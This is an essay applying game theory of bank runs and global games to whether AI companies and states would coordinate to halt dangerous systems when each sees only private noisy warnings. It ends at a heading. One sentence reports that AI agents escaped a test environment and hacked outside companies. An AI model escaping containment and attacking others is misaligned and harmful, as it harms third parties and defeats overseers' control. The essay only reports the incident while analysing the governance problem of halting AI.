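# Coordinating AI shutdown when each actor sees only its own noisy warning signs

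## When is halting an AI system a coordination problem?

In a coordination problem, each party's best choice depends on what the others choose, so a group can settle into an outcome that every member likes less than another available one. Shutting down a dangerous AI system can be a coordination problem. Several companies, and perhaps some governments, run very capable systems at the same time. A company that stops alone loses customers, income and influence to those that continue, but if they all stop together, each loses much less because none gains on the others.

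Economists have studied the same structure in bank runs and currency crises. Their main tool is the global game, a model in which each player gets only a noisy signal of the true state. No published paper seems to treat AI shutdown as a full global game, and the nearest AI papers deal with pausing development rather than switching off a system that people already use. The payoff model below therefore takes its form from economics. Whether it fits AI is an open question, and the answer depends largely on why actors would lose by halting.

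### Operators and their evidence

An operator is a company, agency or state that decides whether an AI system keeps running. Halting a system means switching it off or stopping its further training. An operator gives up future products if it stops training, but switching off a running model immediately cuts off everyone who depends on it. Most of the public debate so far has been about stopping training.

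Operators learn about danger mainly from evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves), incidents inside the company, and logs of system activity. Much of this information stays inside the company. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the AI company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, staff are to keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for problems. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, but it may redact passages for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets or privacy, or to withhold details that could help someone cause harm. Most of its staff can read the full report, while rivals see only the public version.

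The evidence is also hard to interpret, even for the operator that holds it. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said in the same notice that ruling this out was becoming difficult and relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Another company might have reached a different conclusion about the same model. Evidence like this, which only one operator sees and which may be misleading, is called a private signal.

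### Bank runs and common knowledge

Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig's *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983) is the classic account of a coordination problem with two possible outcomes. In their model, a bank invests its depositors' money in a long project that pays well if left to finish but only returns the stake if ended early. Some depositors will turn out to need their money early, so the bank promises them slightly more than they put in and pays people in order of arrival until the money runs out.

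Suppose a hundred depositors each put $1 in a bank. Each dollar left invested grows to $1.50, and anyone who withdraws early gets $1.10. If only the 25 who need cash withdraw, they take $27.50, the remaining $72.50 grows to $108.75, and each of the 75 who waited gets $1.45, more than they would have got by withdrawing. But if everyone else withdraws, the bank runs out of money after about 90 people and anyone who waits gets nothing, so withdrawing is better. Waiting pays more until about 73 of the hundred withdraw.

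Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that nobody can do better by changing course alone. The bank's investments are the same in each, and only depositors' expectations of one another differ. The underlying property is what game theorists call strategic complementarity, which means that an action becomes more attractive as more of the others take it. Diamond and Dybvig also showed how deposit insurance removes the bad outcome. A depositor who is sure of being paid has no reason to run, so in the model nobody runs and the insurer never pays.

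The result depends on an easily missed assumption that the bank's condition is common knowledge, meaning that all the depositors know it, know that the others know it, and so on without end. Suppose a testing laboratory sends two operators the same alarming result in private letters. Both now know of the danger, but neither knows that the other knows, so neither can count on the other to halt. If the laboratory had instead read the result aloud with both in the room, each would have seen the other hear it. This public signal would have contained no more information about the danger than the letters, but it could have changed what both operators did.

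### The payoffs

The same structure fits into one line. Let an operator that continues get 0, and let an operator that halts get

θ − c(1 − ℓ)

where ℓ is the share of the other operators that halt. The danger level θ (theta) is the operator's net gain from halting if all the others halt too. It rises with the true danger, and it can be negative, because a halt wastes a useful system if the danger is small. The competitive penalty c is what an operator loses by halting when nobody else does. Each further operator that halts takes away part of that penalty.

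With c = 10, halting pays as follows:

| Danger level θ | Nobody else halts | Half the others halt | All the others halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −12 | −7 | −2 |
| 6 | −4 | 1 | 6 |
| 12 | 2 | 7 | 12 |

When θ is below 0, an operator does worse by halting even if all the others halt, so nobody halts. When θ is above c, an operator does better by halting even if no one else does, so everyone halts. Economists call these two ranges dominance regions, because in each of them one action is best whatever the others do. Between them, at θ = 6 for example, an operator would lose 4 by halting alone and gain 6 by halting with all the others, so its best choice depends on what it expects them to do. If θ is common knowledge and lies in this middle range, "nobody halts" and "everybody halts" are both equilibria, and the size of the danger does not determine which one occurs.

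In the middle range, an operator needs confidence that enough others will halt too. Halting breaks even when the share of others who halt is ℓ = 1 − θ/c, which is 40 percent at θ = 6. A group with exactly that share halting would also be in equilibrium, since every member would be indifferent, but one more halt would lead all of them to halt, and one fewer would lead all of them to keep their systems running.

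Each operator gets θ if all halt and 0 if all continue, so the efficient threshold, the danger level above which a joint halt is worthwhile, is 0. When θ is between 0 and c, operators would gain by halting together but may fail to do so. Under certain conditions, private signals leave only one equilibrium, with a single halting threshold. That result requires both dominance regions to exist, and for AI the upper one, where halting is best whatever other operators do, is not guaranteed.

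### Free-riding, or waiting for company?

The term c(1 − ℓ) is an assumption, and a different assumption gives a different game. Suppose that halting has no effect on competition and that its only benefit is a safer world for everyone. Each halt lowers the expected losses of all five operators by 3, and the operator that halts gives up 10. Halting therefore leaves an operator 7 worse off, whether it halts alone or joins the other four, because it gets the benefit of their halts either way. So nobody halts, although a joint halt would leave each operator 5 better off (five times 3, minus 10).

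This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by not cooperating, whatever the others do. Reassurance does not help, because an operator certain that the others would halt would keep running its own system with less worry. More danger does not create a second equilibrium either. If the benefit of each halt rises from 3 to 11, every operator halts regardless of what the others do.

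Halting is a coordination problem only if it becomes more attractive to each operator as others halt. Competition is the obvious candidate for making it so. Customers who leave a halted operator can only go to those still running, so an operator has less business to lose by halting when fewer rivals remain. It is less obvious how smoothly this penalty for halting shrinks. A single holdout with enough computing power might serve most of the market, which would keep the penalty near c until the last operator stopped.

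Blame could have the same effect. Courts that judge negligence often look at what others in the trade were doing, and an operator whose system causes a disaster after nine of its ten peers had switched theirs off would struggle to defend itself before a judge or a parliament. Suppose an operator gains h from halting but loses a(1 − ℓ) to competition, and loses gℓ through blame if it continues. The advantage of halting is then (h + g) − (a + g)(1 − ℓ), which is the payoff model again with θ = h + g and c = a + g. However, the operators as a group gain from a joint halt only if h itself is positive, so strong enough blame can keep them in a halt that none of them wanted.

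The danger itself can also create complementarity, where each halt makes the next one more valuable. The five-operator example left this out by assuming that every halt removes the same amount of risk. Suppose instead that each running system has an independent 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that ruins all five operators. With all five running, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 33 percent, and one halt raises it to 41 percent. When four have already halted, the fifth halt raises it from 80 to 100 percent. If each operator loses 100 in a catastrophe and 10 by halting, the first halt isn't worthwhile but the last one is, so all running and all halting are both equilibria even without competition. With a 1 percent risk per system, the effect almost disappears.

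*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, builds on this logic. Two sides choose whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A side gains W if it wins the race and loses W if its rival wins. The winner loses control of its system with probability q, in which case both sides lose D. If one side abstains, the other can build alone, gaining W with probability 1 − q and losing D with probability q, so it does better to abstain too once q exceeds W/(W + D). If D is nine times W, that threshold is 10 percent. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and a stag hunt above it. In a stag hunt, the textbook coordination game, hunters catch the stag only if they all turn up, and each would rather catch a rabbit alone than wait for the stag alone.

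In that model, though, abstaining alone is never the better choice, however high q is, short of certainty, because the rival's system would bring the same catastrophe and abstaining only gives up the chance of winning. The model therefore has no range above c. That range exists only if a system threatens its own operator in a way that switching it off would cure, such as by damaging the operator's networks or exposing it to ruinous lawsuits. Some danger of this sort is real. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked outside companies in July 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. That was a short halt by a company acting alone, and we cannot tell from it whether the company would switch off its main products in the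 same circumstances.

### Which game are the rivals playing?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the most explicit answer for states. It models two states, each choosing between racing to superintelligence and pausing. In the model, a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system, while a state that pauses avoids that risk but slows down. The outcome depends on how far ahead the front-runner is, the winner's advantage (W), uncertainty about the technology (σ), and above all the harm from losing control (C), measured as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

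The paper finds four "strategic worlds". In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Preemption, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, the only stable outcome is a race. Trust is the coordination game, in which a joint pause and a joint race are both stable. In Subversion, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races.

When two states are exactly level in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with σ = 0.1, the paper's formulas make pausing the best reply to a pausing rival once C passes about 1.6, and to a racing rival once C passes about 8.9. Between those values, joint pausing and joint racing are both equilibria. The three ranges match those of the simple payoff model except in the lowest range. When θ is below 0 in the simple model, a joint halt is not worth having, whereas in the low range of Roussel and colleagues it is worth having but will not hold. At C = 1, for example, a joint pause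 is worth 0.50 to each state and a joint race about 0.28, but a state that races while the other pauses gets 0.57.

In this model, halting is a coordination problem only when the two actors are fairly evenly matched. By the same formulas, once the front-runner's chance of winning passes about 79 percent, no value of C gives two equilibria. For example, when that chance is 88 percent and C = 2, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races, regardless of what the other does.

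Pausing in the model is more like very careful development than shutdown, because a "paused" state can still win the race. Roussel and colleagues also argue that room for a moratorium is growing, citing open letters, opinion polls and new government institutes as signs of rising concern. These are evidence of public alarm, but only indirect evidence of how the people in charge would weigh C against victory. The model also assumes that both states know C. Private signals would give them differing beliefs about it, a case Roussel and colleagues leave to future work.

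*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) offers the closest model for companies. In it, two firms advance a technology until each decides to stop for good. More advanced technology brings more profit and a higher chance of a disaster that wipes out both firms. While the risk is low, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does. Once the risk is high relative to the profit from going further, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. The two firms can therefore begin in a contest and end up in a coordination problem as the danger grows. The outcome also depends on how quickly each firm learns that the other has stopped. If they learn at once, both stop by a definite point, because the one that stops knows the other will follow. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, racing until disaster is also an equilibrium.

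At the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied. The blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange from Robert Wright's newsletter. In a joint session with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good but "would require some coordination". Amodei wished for five to ten years instead of one or two. When the moderator suggested that he could just slow down, Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an enforceable agreement with them was very hard to get.

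It is unclear who said the best-known line from that session, "I would prefer that". The World Economic Forum's transcript, which was generated by speech-recognition software, attributes it to Hassabis, but Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* and Fudenberg and Koh attribute it to Amodei.

The Davos remarks do not settle which game the companies are in. Transformer took them as an admission of being stuck in a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios used the same term that summer, when more than 1,200 AI company employees called for an international way to pace development. Fudenberg and Koh read the remarks as describing a coordination problem. In either game, players would prefer a joint pause to a joint race and would recommend one. The games differ in whether a company would still hold back once its rivals had stopped, and nobody at Davos asked that. Amodei's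 word "enforceable" hints at a prisoner's dilemma, where each side needs a way to punish cheating as well as proof that the other has stopped. In a coordination game, proof is enough. He seems to have had a prisoner's dilemma in mind for China and a coordination problem for his peers. Without chip sales to China, he said, the matter would be between him and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out".

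A month later Anthropic provided better evidence, because it wrote down a rule for its own conduct. Under its earlier policy, it had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped this commitment in the version of 24 February 2026, citing "a collective action problem". Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might end up less safe.

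An appendix of conditional promises replaced the old promise. Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if all competitors at that level can show that they have contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic cannot yet match them. In terms of the payoff model, the company promises to hold back when c is small, because nobody is close enough to take its place, or when the others are already being careful. It promises nothing if even one close competitor is not being careful. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, kept the appendix.

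This closely resembles strategic complementarity, but the evidence is limited. The promises cover delay rather than shutting down a running system, and matching rivals' safety measures rather than joining a halt. The company also warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition applies, and it later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. The change was also smaller than it looked. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the old policy already had an escape clause for cases where competitors did not keep to similar standards. A company that only wanted to avoid losing money could also make the same argument about careless rivals.

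Williams and Freund mention another reason for the rewrite. Under the old rules, if the company declared that a model had crossed a threshold, it could have to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause, so it had an incentive not to declare it. An operator that must halt when it finds warning signs in its own system also has a reason not to look for them.

### Where the bank-run comparison breaks down

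A bank run is usually harmful in itself. It forces the bank to break off sound investments and leaves depositors as a group poorer than if they had kept their money in the bank, so a bank regulator can simply try to stop runs. A collective AI halt may remedy a harm or be a wasteful false alarm, depending on whether θ is above or below 0. A regulator of AI would want operators to halt together in the first case and keep going in the second, often without knowing which case it is.

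Depositors and AI operators also have opposite incentives about timing. The first depositor in the queue gets $1.10 and the last gets nothing, so fear makes people hurry, and one frightened depositor can start a run. A halt needs an operator willing to lose money first, because the first to halt bears the full competitive penalty and the last bears almost none of it. Even operators that want a halt therefore have a reason to let someone else begin. Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms learn of each other's stops with a delay, each would like to stop second, which leads to a war of attrition.

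An operator that halts resembles a depositor who leaves money in the bank. Both do well if the others do the same, and both lose badly if they are alone. Diamond and Dybvig's remedy, deposit insurance, therefore carries over, at least on paper. If a government promised to compensate any operator that halted while others carried on for its competitive losses, halting would yield θ regardless of what the others did. All operators would then halt once θ rose above 0, and the government would owe nothing. In practice, it is very hard to measure what an AI company has lost by halting for three months while its rivals trained new models, whereas a deposit insurer can simply count a depositor's dollars.

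## How do noisy private warnings produce one halting threshold?

Without such a guarantee, operators in the middle range of danger face two equilibria, and the payoffs alone do not determine which one they reach. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), Carlsson and van Damme traced this ambiguity to the assumption that the payoffs are common knowledge. They studied games in which two players each choose between two actions and see the payoffs with a small error. As the error shrinks towards zero, only one outcome survives, although both would be equilibria with no error.

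In *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (1998), the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin extended the idea to large groups to explain the timing of speculative attacks on fixed exchange rates. By most accounts, Europe's exchange rate system had been open to attack for at least two years before the crisis of the early 1990s, and a theory with two equilibria could not explain why the attack came when it did. Once each speculator in the model sees the state of the economy with a little noise, there is a single critical state below which the government always gives up the fixed rate and above which it never does.

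*Global Games*, a survey of the field by Morris and Shin (2000), works through an investment game in which the payoff from investing is θ − 1 + ℓ. This equals the halting payoff θ − c(1 − ℓ) when c = 1, so the same derivation applies to operators, with investing renamed halting.

### Closing in from both sides

Suppose each operator sees only its own signal, x = θ + ε, where the error ε is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and is independent of the others' errors. All the operators know that signals arise this way, and before seeing them, they regard every danger level θ as equally likely (a "flat prior"). An operator's best estimate of θ is then x. Its best guess of any rival's signal is also x, with a standard deviation of √2 × σ, because the difference between the two signals includes both operators' errors.

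When c = 1 and σ = 0.1, an operator with a signal above 1 halts and one with a signal below 0 keeps running, whatever the others do. For signals between 0 and 1, the best choice depends on what the others do.

An operator with a signal of 0.95 would expect to lose 0.05 by halting alone, but it knows that any rival with a signal above 1 will halt, and there is a 36 percent chance that a given rival has one. This lowers the expected penalty from 1 to 0.64, so halting is worth at least 0.31. The same calculation breaks even at a signal of about 0.85, so every operator above that halts. At the other end, an operator with a signal of 0.05 would halt only if it were nearly sure that its rivals would too. It knows there is a 36 percent chance that a given rival has a signal below 0 and will keep running, so it keeps running too, as does every operator with a signal below 0.15.

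In the next round, operators just below 0.85 know that everyone above 0.85 halts, and operators just above 0.15 know that everyone below 0.15 doesn't.

| Round of reasoning | Operators keep running below | Operators halt above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

By the fifteenth round both limits are within 0.01 of 0.5, and they converge there. Game theorists call this procedure the iterated elimination of dominated strategies. It assumes only that operators are rational, know that the others are rational, and so on. Nobody has to expect a particular equilibrium at the start. With a smaller σ, each round moves the limits less, so more rounds are needed, but the limits still converge to 0.5.

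The process starts from the two dominance regions. An operator with a signal of 0.6 may be almost certain that the true danger is below 1, and that its rivals are certain of this too. It still halts because of a chain of reasoning that begins with operators above 1. If no danger level would make an operator halt alone, the right-hand column of the table would have no first entry.

### Why the threshold is half the penalty

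We can find the meeting point without going through the rounds. Suppose that five operators all use the same halting threshold and that one of them has a signal exactly on it. Each of the others halts only if its signal is higher. Since all five signals contain the same θ, they rank in the same order as the operators' errors. With a flat prior, the operator at the threshold has nothing to compare its signal with, so it cannot tell whether its own error is high or low. It is therefore equally likely to hold any of the five ranks, and the number of others halting is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, an average of half of them.

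With a very large number of operators, every share ℓ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The share of signals above an operator's own is 1 − F(ε), where ε is that operator's error and F is the cumulative distribution of the errors. If that distribution is continuous, F(ε) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and so is 1 − F(ε). The lecture notes *Global Games I* (Oyama, 2023) give this proof, which does not require the errors to be normal or to average zero.

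An operator exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between halting and running. It expects half the penalty, so

θ* − c/2 = 0, or θ* = c/2.

The threshold is 0.2 when c = 0.4, 0.5 when c = 1, and 5 when c = 10. With c = 10, operators with accurate signals would halt at a danger level of 6 and keep running at 4, although both levels allow two equilibria under common knowledge. The threshold is the same for two operators as for two thousand.

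Morris and Shin point out that an operator could reach the right decision with much less effort. It could estimate θ from its signal, assume that every value of ℓ is equally likely, and choose the better action. That assumption is wrong for most operators. For example, with c = 1 and σ = 0.1, an operator with a signal of 0.7 should expect about 92 percent of the others to halt. But halting already looks worthwhile to it at 50 percent, so the rule gives the same answer as the full chain of reasoning. Experiments can test whether people actually behave this way.

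### The general condition

The same method works for other payoffs. If π(ℓ, θ) is the net gain from halting when a share ℓ of the others halts, the threshold is the danger level at which this gain, averaged over all values of ℓ from 0 to 1, is zero:

∫₀¹ π(ℓ, θ*) dℓ = 0.

According to Morris and Shin, a single threshold requires that halting never become less attractive as more of the others halt or as the danger rises. Both dominance regions must also exist, the average gain from halting must equal zero at only one danger level, and the payoffs must satisfy a mild continuity condition. If the prior is flat and each operator's payoff depends directly on its own signal, the threshold is exact however noisy the signals are. With any other smooth prior, it is approximately right once the noise is small. Heinemann and Illing (2000), in *Speculative Attacks*, extended the currency result to more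 kinds of distribution and found that it still holds when people could coordinate on "sunspots", meaning irrelevant public events.

The general condition is useful for AI because the competitive penalty for halting may not fall linearly as more operators halt. If a single holdout can serve most of the market, the first few halts do little to reduce the penalty. Suppose the penalty is c(1 − ℓ³), where ℓ is the share of other operators that halt. If half of them halt, the penalty falls by only an eighth. The average of ℓ³ between 0 and 1 is a quarter, so the threshold is 3c/4, compared with c/2 in the linear case. If the first few halts removed most of the penalty, as with c(1 − ℓ)³, the threshold would be c/4. The threshold therefore depends as much on how the market divides among the operators still running as on the size of c.

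Operators may also have more than two choices, such as slowing down, stopping training, or switching off a running system. David Frankel, Stephen Morris and Pauzner proved that there is still a unique outcome with any number of players and actions as the noise vanishes, provided that stronger action becomes more attractive as others take stronger action. But with more than two actions, that outcome can depend on fine details of the noise.

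John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called an equilibrium risk-dominant if, roughly, it is the safer bet for a player who has no idea what the other will do. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, this means the action that is best when the other player is equally likely to choose either one. With two operators, one that halts gains θ if the other halts too and loses c − θ if it doesn't, so halting is risk-dominant when θ is greater than c − θ, which again means θ > c/2. Carlsson and van Damme proved that vanishing noise selects the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-player, two-action games generally. Risk dominance depends on how each player's possible gain compares with its possible loss, not on how much better off everyone would be in the other equilibrium.

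### Almost common knowledge

It seems surprising that a tiny error in the signals matters so much. If two operators have very accurate signals, each knows the danger almost exactly, knows that the other does, and knows that the other knows this. Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game (1989) shows why even a long chain of such knowledge may not be enough for them to coordinate. The numbers here come from the version in Weinstein and Yildiz's *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (2007).

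Let c = 1, and let θ be −0.4 or 0.4 with equal probability. The first operator learns the value of θ. If it is 0.4, the first operator's computer automatically sends a message to the second operator's computer. The two computers automatically confirm every message they receive, including confirmations, until one fails to arrive. Each message has a 50 percent chance of failing. Both operators then decide whether to halt.

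If θ is −0.4, the first operator keeps running. A second operator that has received nothing thinks there is a two-thirds chance that θ is −0.4 and a one-third chance that θ is 0.4 and the first message was lost. Halting would be worth at most −0.8, so it keeps running. If the first operator knows that θ is 0.4 but has received no confirmation, either its message or the reply was lost, and its message is twice as likely to be the one lost. There is then a two-thirds chance that the second operator heard nothing and will keep running, so halting is worth at most 0.4 − 0.67 = −0.27, and the first operator keeps running too. The same argument applies to an operator that has received one message, then two, and so on. Neither operator halts even after a hundred messages, when both know that a joint halt would be worth 0.4 to each of them.

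A more reliable connection does not help. Even if only one message in a million fails, an operator waiting for a confirmation thinks it slightly more likely than not that its own last message failed, because the confirmation could be sent only if that message arrived. Halting is then worth about 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which is still a loss. Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2022), in *Rubinstein’s Proof*, showed that when acting together gains 2 and acting alone loses 4, nobody acts, however rarely messages fail. *Faulty Communication*, a later paper, extends the result to messages with more realistic timing, and to groups of more than two who meet in public but never all at once.

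If θ had been common knowledge, both operators could have halted. In the electronic mail game, as in the global game, each operator thinks there is a roughly even chance that the other is one step less sure than itself. When θ is below c/2, those odds are not good enough to justify halting.

### Bank runs, where complementarity partly fails

Bank runs seem to break the first of Morris and Shin's conditions. For the hundred depositors, withdrawing becomes more attractive as others withdraw, but only until the bank runs out of money at about 91 withdrawals. If all hundred try to withdraw, some get nothing, and the average payment falls from about $1.10 to $1. Waiting pays nothing in either case, so the advantage of withdrawing shrinks by about ten cents.

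Goldstein and Pauzner (2005), in *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, found a way around this. In their model, the long-term investment may fail, and each depositor has a slightly noisy signal of how likely it is to succeed. As long as waiting is the better choice, each extra withdrawal makes waiting less attractive. This complementarity fails only where depositors already prefer to run.

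Goldstein and Pauzner first look for an equilibrium in which every depositor runs below a common signal and waits above it. A depositor's errors are spread evenly over a fixed range, so it can infer from its signal that the true state lies in a window of fixed width, with every point equally likely. A depositor exactly at the threshold is indifferent, so the gains from waiting in the upper part of its window balance the losses in the lower part. If the signal is a little lower, the window slides down, losing a stretch where waiting is better and adding one where running is better, so the depositor runs. If the signal is a little higher, the opposite happens. This step works as long as the advantage of waiting changes sign only once. Goldstein and Pauzner then show that no other kind of equilibrium exists, which relies on the stronger condition of one-sided complementarity and on the evenly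 spread errors. Morris and Shin could extend the first step to many other kinds of noise, but did not know whether the second extends as well.

The incentives in an AI halt could follow a similar pattern. When most operators have stopped, the few still running may gain so many customers that one more halt makes running more tempting for them. If they would still rather halt, complementarity fails only where halting is already the better choice, as with the depositors, and the argument should still apply. If the last operator would rather keep the whole market to itself, the advantage of halting changes sign twice as more operators stop, and a complete halt is not an equilibrium.

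### If halting alone never pays

The upper dominance region is the weakest part of the theory when applied to AI, because halting alone may not protect an operator from its rivals' systems, however great the danger.

Suppose we change the payoffs so that halting yields θ if at least a share k of the others also halt, and a loss of c if fewer do. An operator that expects nobody else to halt then expects to lose c by halting, however large θ is. Nobody halting is therefore an equilibrium at every level of danger, with or without noise.

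The elimination still works from below. An operator at a common threshold thinks every value of ℓ equally likely, so it sees a probability 1 − k that enough others will halt. With small noise and a flat prior it breaks even when (1 − k)θ = kc, which gives

θ* = kc/(1 − k).

With c = 1, the threshold is 1 if half of the others have to halt, 4 if 80 percent do, and 9 if 90 percent do. No operator halts in any equilibrium below the threshold. Above it, operators might all halt or all carry on, and the theory does not determine which.

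Goldstein and Pauzner faced the same problem in reverse, because in the standard model a depositor who expects everyone else to run should run too, however sound the bank's investments are. They added an upper dominance region by assuming that in extremely good times the bank's investments pay in full even if it sells them early. They also suggested a more natural justification, that an outside investor would buy the bank if its prospects were certain to be excellent. Without such a region their model has several equilibria, but they found that several standard selection criteria still pick the same threshold equilibrium. This is less reassuring for AI, because every operator is already running its systems, and the equilibrium in which nobody ever halts only requires them to continue.

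An outside party, such as a government, could supply the missing region here too, by promising to cover the losses of any operator that halts alone when the danger is extreme. In the model, this region can be very remote and still set off the chain of reasoning. With small noise, the government would almost never have to pay, because at such danger levels everyone would be halting anyway. This promise would be much narrower than full insurance, but it would leave the threshold at θ* instead of lowering it to 0.

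### When the noise is large

These results rely on a flat prior or on small noise, and evidence about AI danger may satisfy neither condition. Shadmehr and Bernhardt's *Monotone and Bounded Interval Equilibria in a Coordination Game with Information Aggregation* analyses two players with substantial noise and no upper dominance region. One example is a pair of army officers, each deciding whether to join a coup that succeeds only if both do. There is always an equilibrium in which neither player acts. Threshold equilibria also exist, but only if the loss from acting alone is below a certain limit.

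The limit arises because an operator with an extreme signal suspects that part of it is error. Suppose that operators expect θ to be around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that the errors in their signals have the same standard deviation. An operator that sees a signal of 4 estimates the danger at 2 and expects its rival to have seen about 2. It sees only a 5 percent chance that the rival's signal is above 4. So if the threshold is very high, an operator whose signal just reaches it expects to halt alone. If we put these numbers into Shadmehr and Bernhardt's equations, with a payoff of 0 for continuing, we find that no halting threshold exists once c exceeds about 0.49. More accurate signals raise that limit.

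Shadmehr and Bernhardt also found stranger equilibria, in which players act on middling signals and do nothing on high ones. In one numerical case, restated in terms of halting with c = 1, the danger averages 5 and two operators halt only on signals between about −5 and 3.1, roughly the mildest 9 percent. Each keeps running after a severe warning because it expects the other to have had a severe warning too, and to keep running. Real companies seem unlikely to settle into such a pattern. Shadmehr and Bernhardt show that it disappears when noise is small or the penalty for acting alone is large enough, and that it can occur only if joint action is worthwhile on average before any signals arrive.

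Another of their examples matters more for the idea of a limited government promise, because it has an equilibrium without a single threshold even though both dominance regions exist. The signal errors are as large as the variation in θ, and the dominance regions are so remote that signals almost never reach them. A remote dominance region can determine what everyone does only if operators' signals are accurate compared with their prior beliefs.

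### What operators believe about one another

Weinstein and Yildiz raised the deeper objection that Carlsson and van Damme removed the ambiguity by adding a particular kind of small uncertainty, and that a different kind can lead to the opposite outcome.

Their example changes one number in the electronic mail game, so that the alternative to θ = 0.4 is 1.2 instead of −0.4. The first operator halts if it sees 1.2, since halting alone then pays off. A second operator that has received no message thinks there is a two-thirds chance that θ is 1.2, so it halts too. A first operator that knows θ is 0.4 and is still waiting for a confirmation thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the second has heard nothing and will halt. Halting is then worth at least 0.4 − 0.33 = 0.07 to the first operator, so it halts, and the same reasoning applies for every number of messages. In both versions, operators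 that have exchanged a hundred messages know that θ is 0.4, and know that the other knows, through about a hundred layers, but they all keep running in the original version and all halt in the changed one.

Weinstein and Yildiz proved that this holds generally if, as Carlsson and van Damme assumed, each action would be dominant at some possible payoff. When rational players could take any of several actions, then for each of those actions, some small change in the players' beliefs makes it the only one they can rationally take. A change is small if it leaves many layers of belief, starting with the first, almost the same. Someone who has observed only those layers cannot tell which change applies. An analyst who predicts that operators will halt above c/2 is therefore assuming something about their beliefs that no one could check directly.

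One answer, from Penta (2013), is that the theorem drops every common-knowledge assumption about payoffs, which is a needlessly demanding test in many settings. For instance, if it is common knowledge that no operator could ever gain by halting alone, the version with 1.2 cannot arise. The example also requires messages to fail more than a third of the time. Otherwise, when one operator is waiting for a confirmation, the other is not likely enough to be a step behind. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge a related result by Atsushi Kajii and Morris that if θ = 0.4 has to be very likely from the start, nearby models can select only the risk-dominant outcome, which here is to keep running.

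In 2007 slides for *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, Morris and Shin listed criticisms of the theory, including that nobody may know what its "noisy signals" are in real life. This criticism has less force for AI, where evaluations and incident logs are obvious candidates. The most direct reply is in the published paper, Morris, Shin and Yildiz (2016), which one of the original critics co-wrote. They did not assume a particular signal structure and worked instead with "rank beliefs", the probability each player assigns to its own payoff parameter being higher than its opponent's. If the players' rank beliefs are close to common knowledge, only one action is rational, and they argue that this drives the results in ordinary global games. In the standard model, the rank belief is one half, which is the same even chance of ranking above or below a rival that produced c/2.

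For AI, the assumption is that each operator thinks it as likely as not that it is more worried than its rivals, and takes for granted that the others think the same. This may not hold, because a company that prides itself on caution may believe that it sees danger more readily than its competitors do. Suppose that two operators each put an 80 percent chance on being the more worried one, and that both know this about each other. An operator at the threshold then sees only a 20 percent chance that its rival will halt, so the halting threshold rises from 0.5c to 0.8c. Each would wait for a much worse warning before halting than an operator who put the chance at 50 percent, even if their evidence were exactly the same.

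## Why would a collective halt come late and then all at once?

If each operator sees an even chance that it is more worried than a rival, operators halt only when the danger level θ reaches c/2, where c is the competitive penalty. But they would all gain from a joint halt at any level above 0. With c = 1, the threshold is 0.5, so at θ = 0.4 nearly every operator with an accurate signal correctly concludes that a joint halt would be worthwhile, yet keeps running. The range of danger in which this happens is c/2 wide, so it grows with the competitive penalty.

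Morris and Shin treat this result as a benchmark, because players can often do better through repeated dealings or institutions. They also give a two-player example in which the gap widens, and it extends easily to many operators. Suppose each halt makes every operator safer, including those still running, so an operator gains δℓ when a share ℓ of the others halt. An operator gets this benefit whether or not it halts, so the benefit doesn't affect its choice and the halting threshold stays at 0.5. But a joint halt is now worth θ + δ to each operator, which lowers the efficient threshold from 0 to −δ. With δ = 0.5, the unanswered range runs from −0.5 to 0.5, twice as wide as before.

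At danger levels between 0 and 0.5, operators would halt if they could count on one another to do the same. Between −0.5 and 0, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, so only payment or compulsion would make them halt. The risk to people outside the companies similarly lowers the danger level at which a halt would be best for society, but it does not change the operators' threshold.

### How sudden the change is

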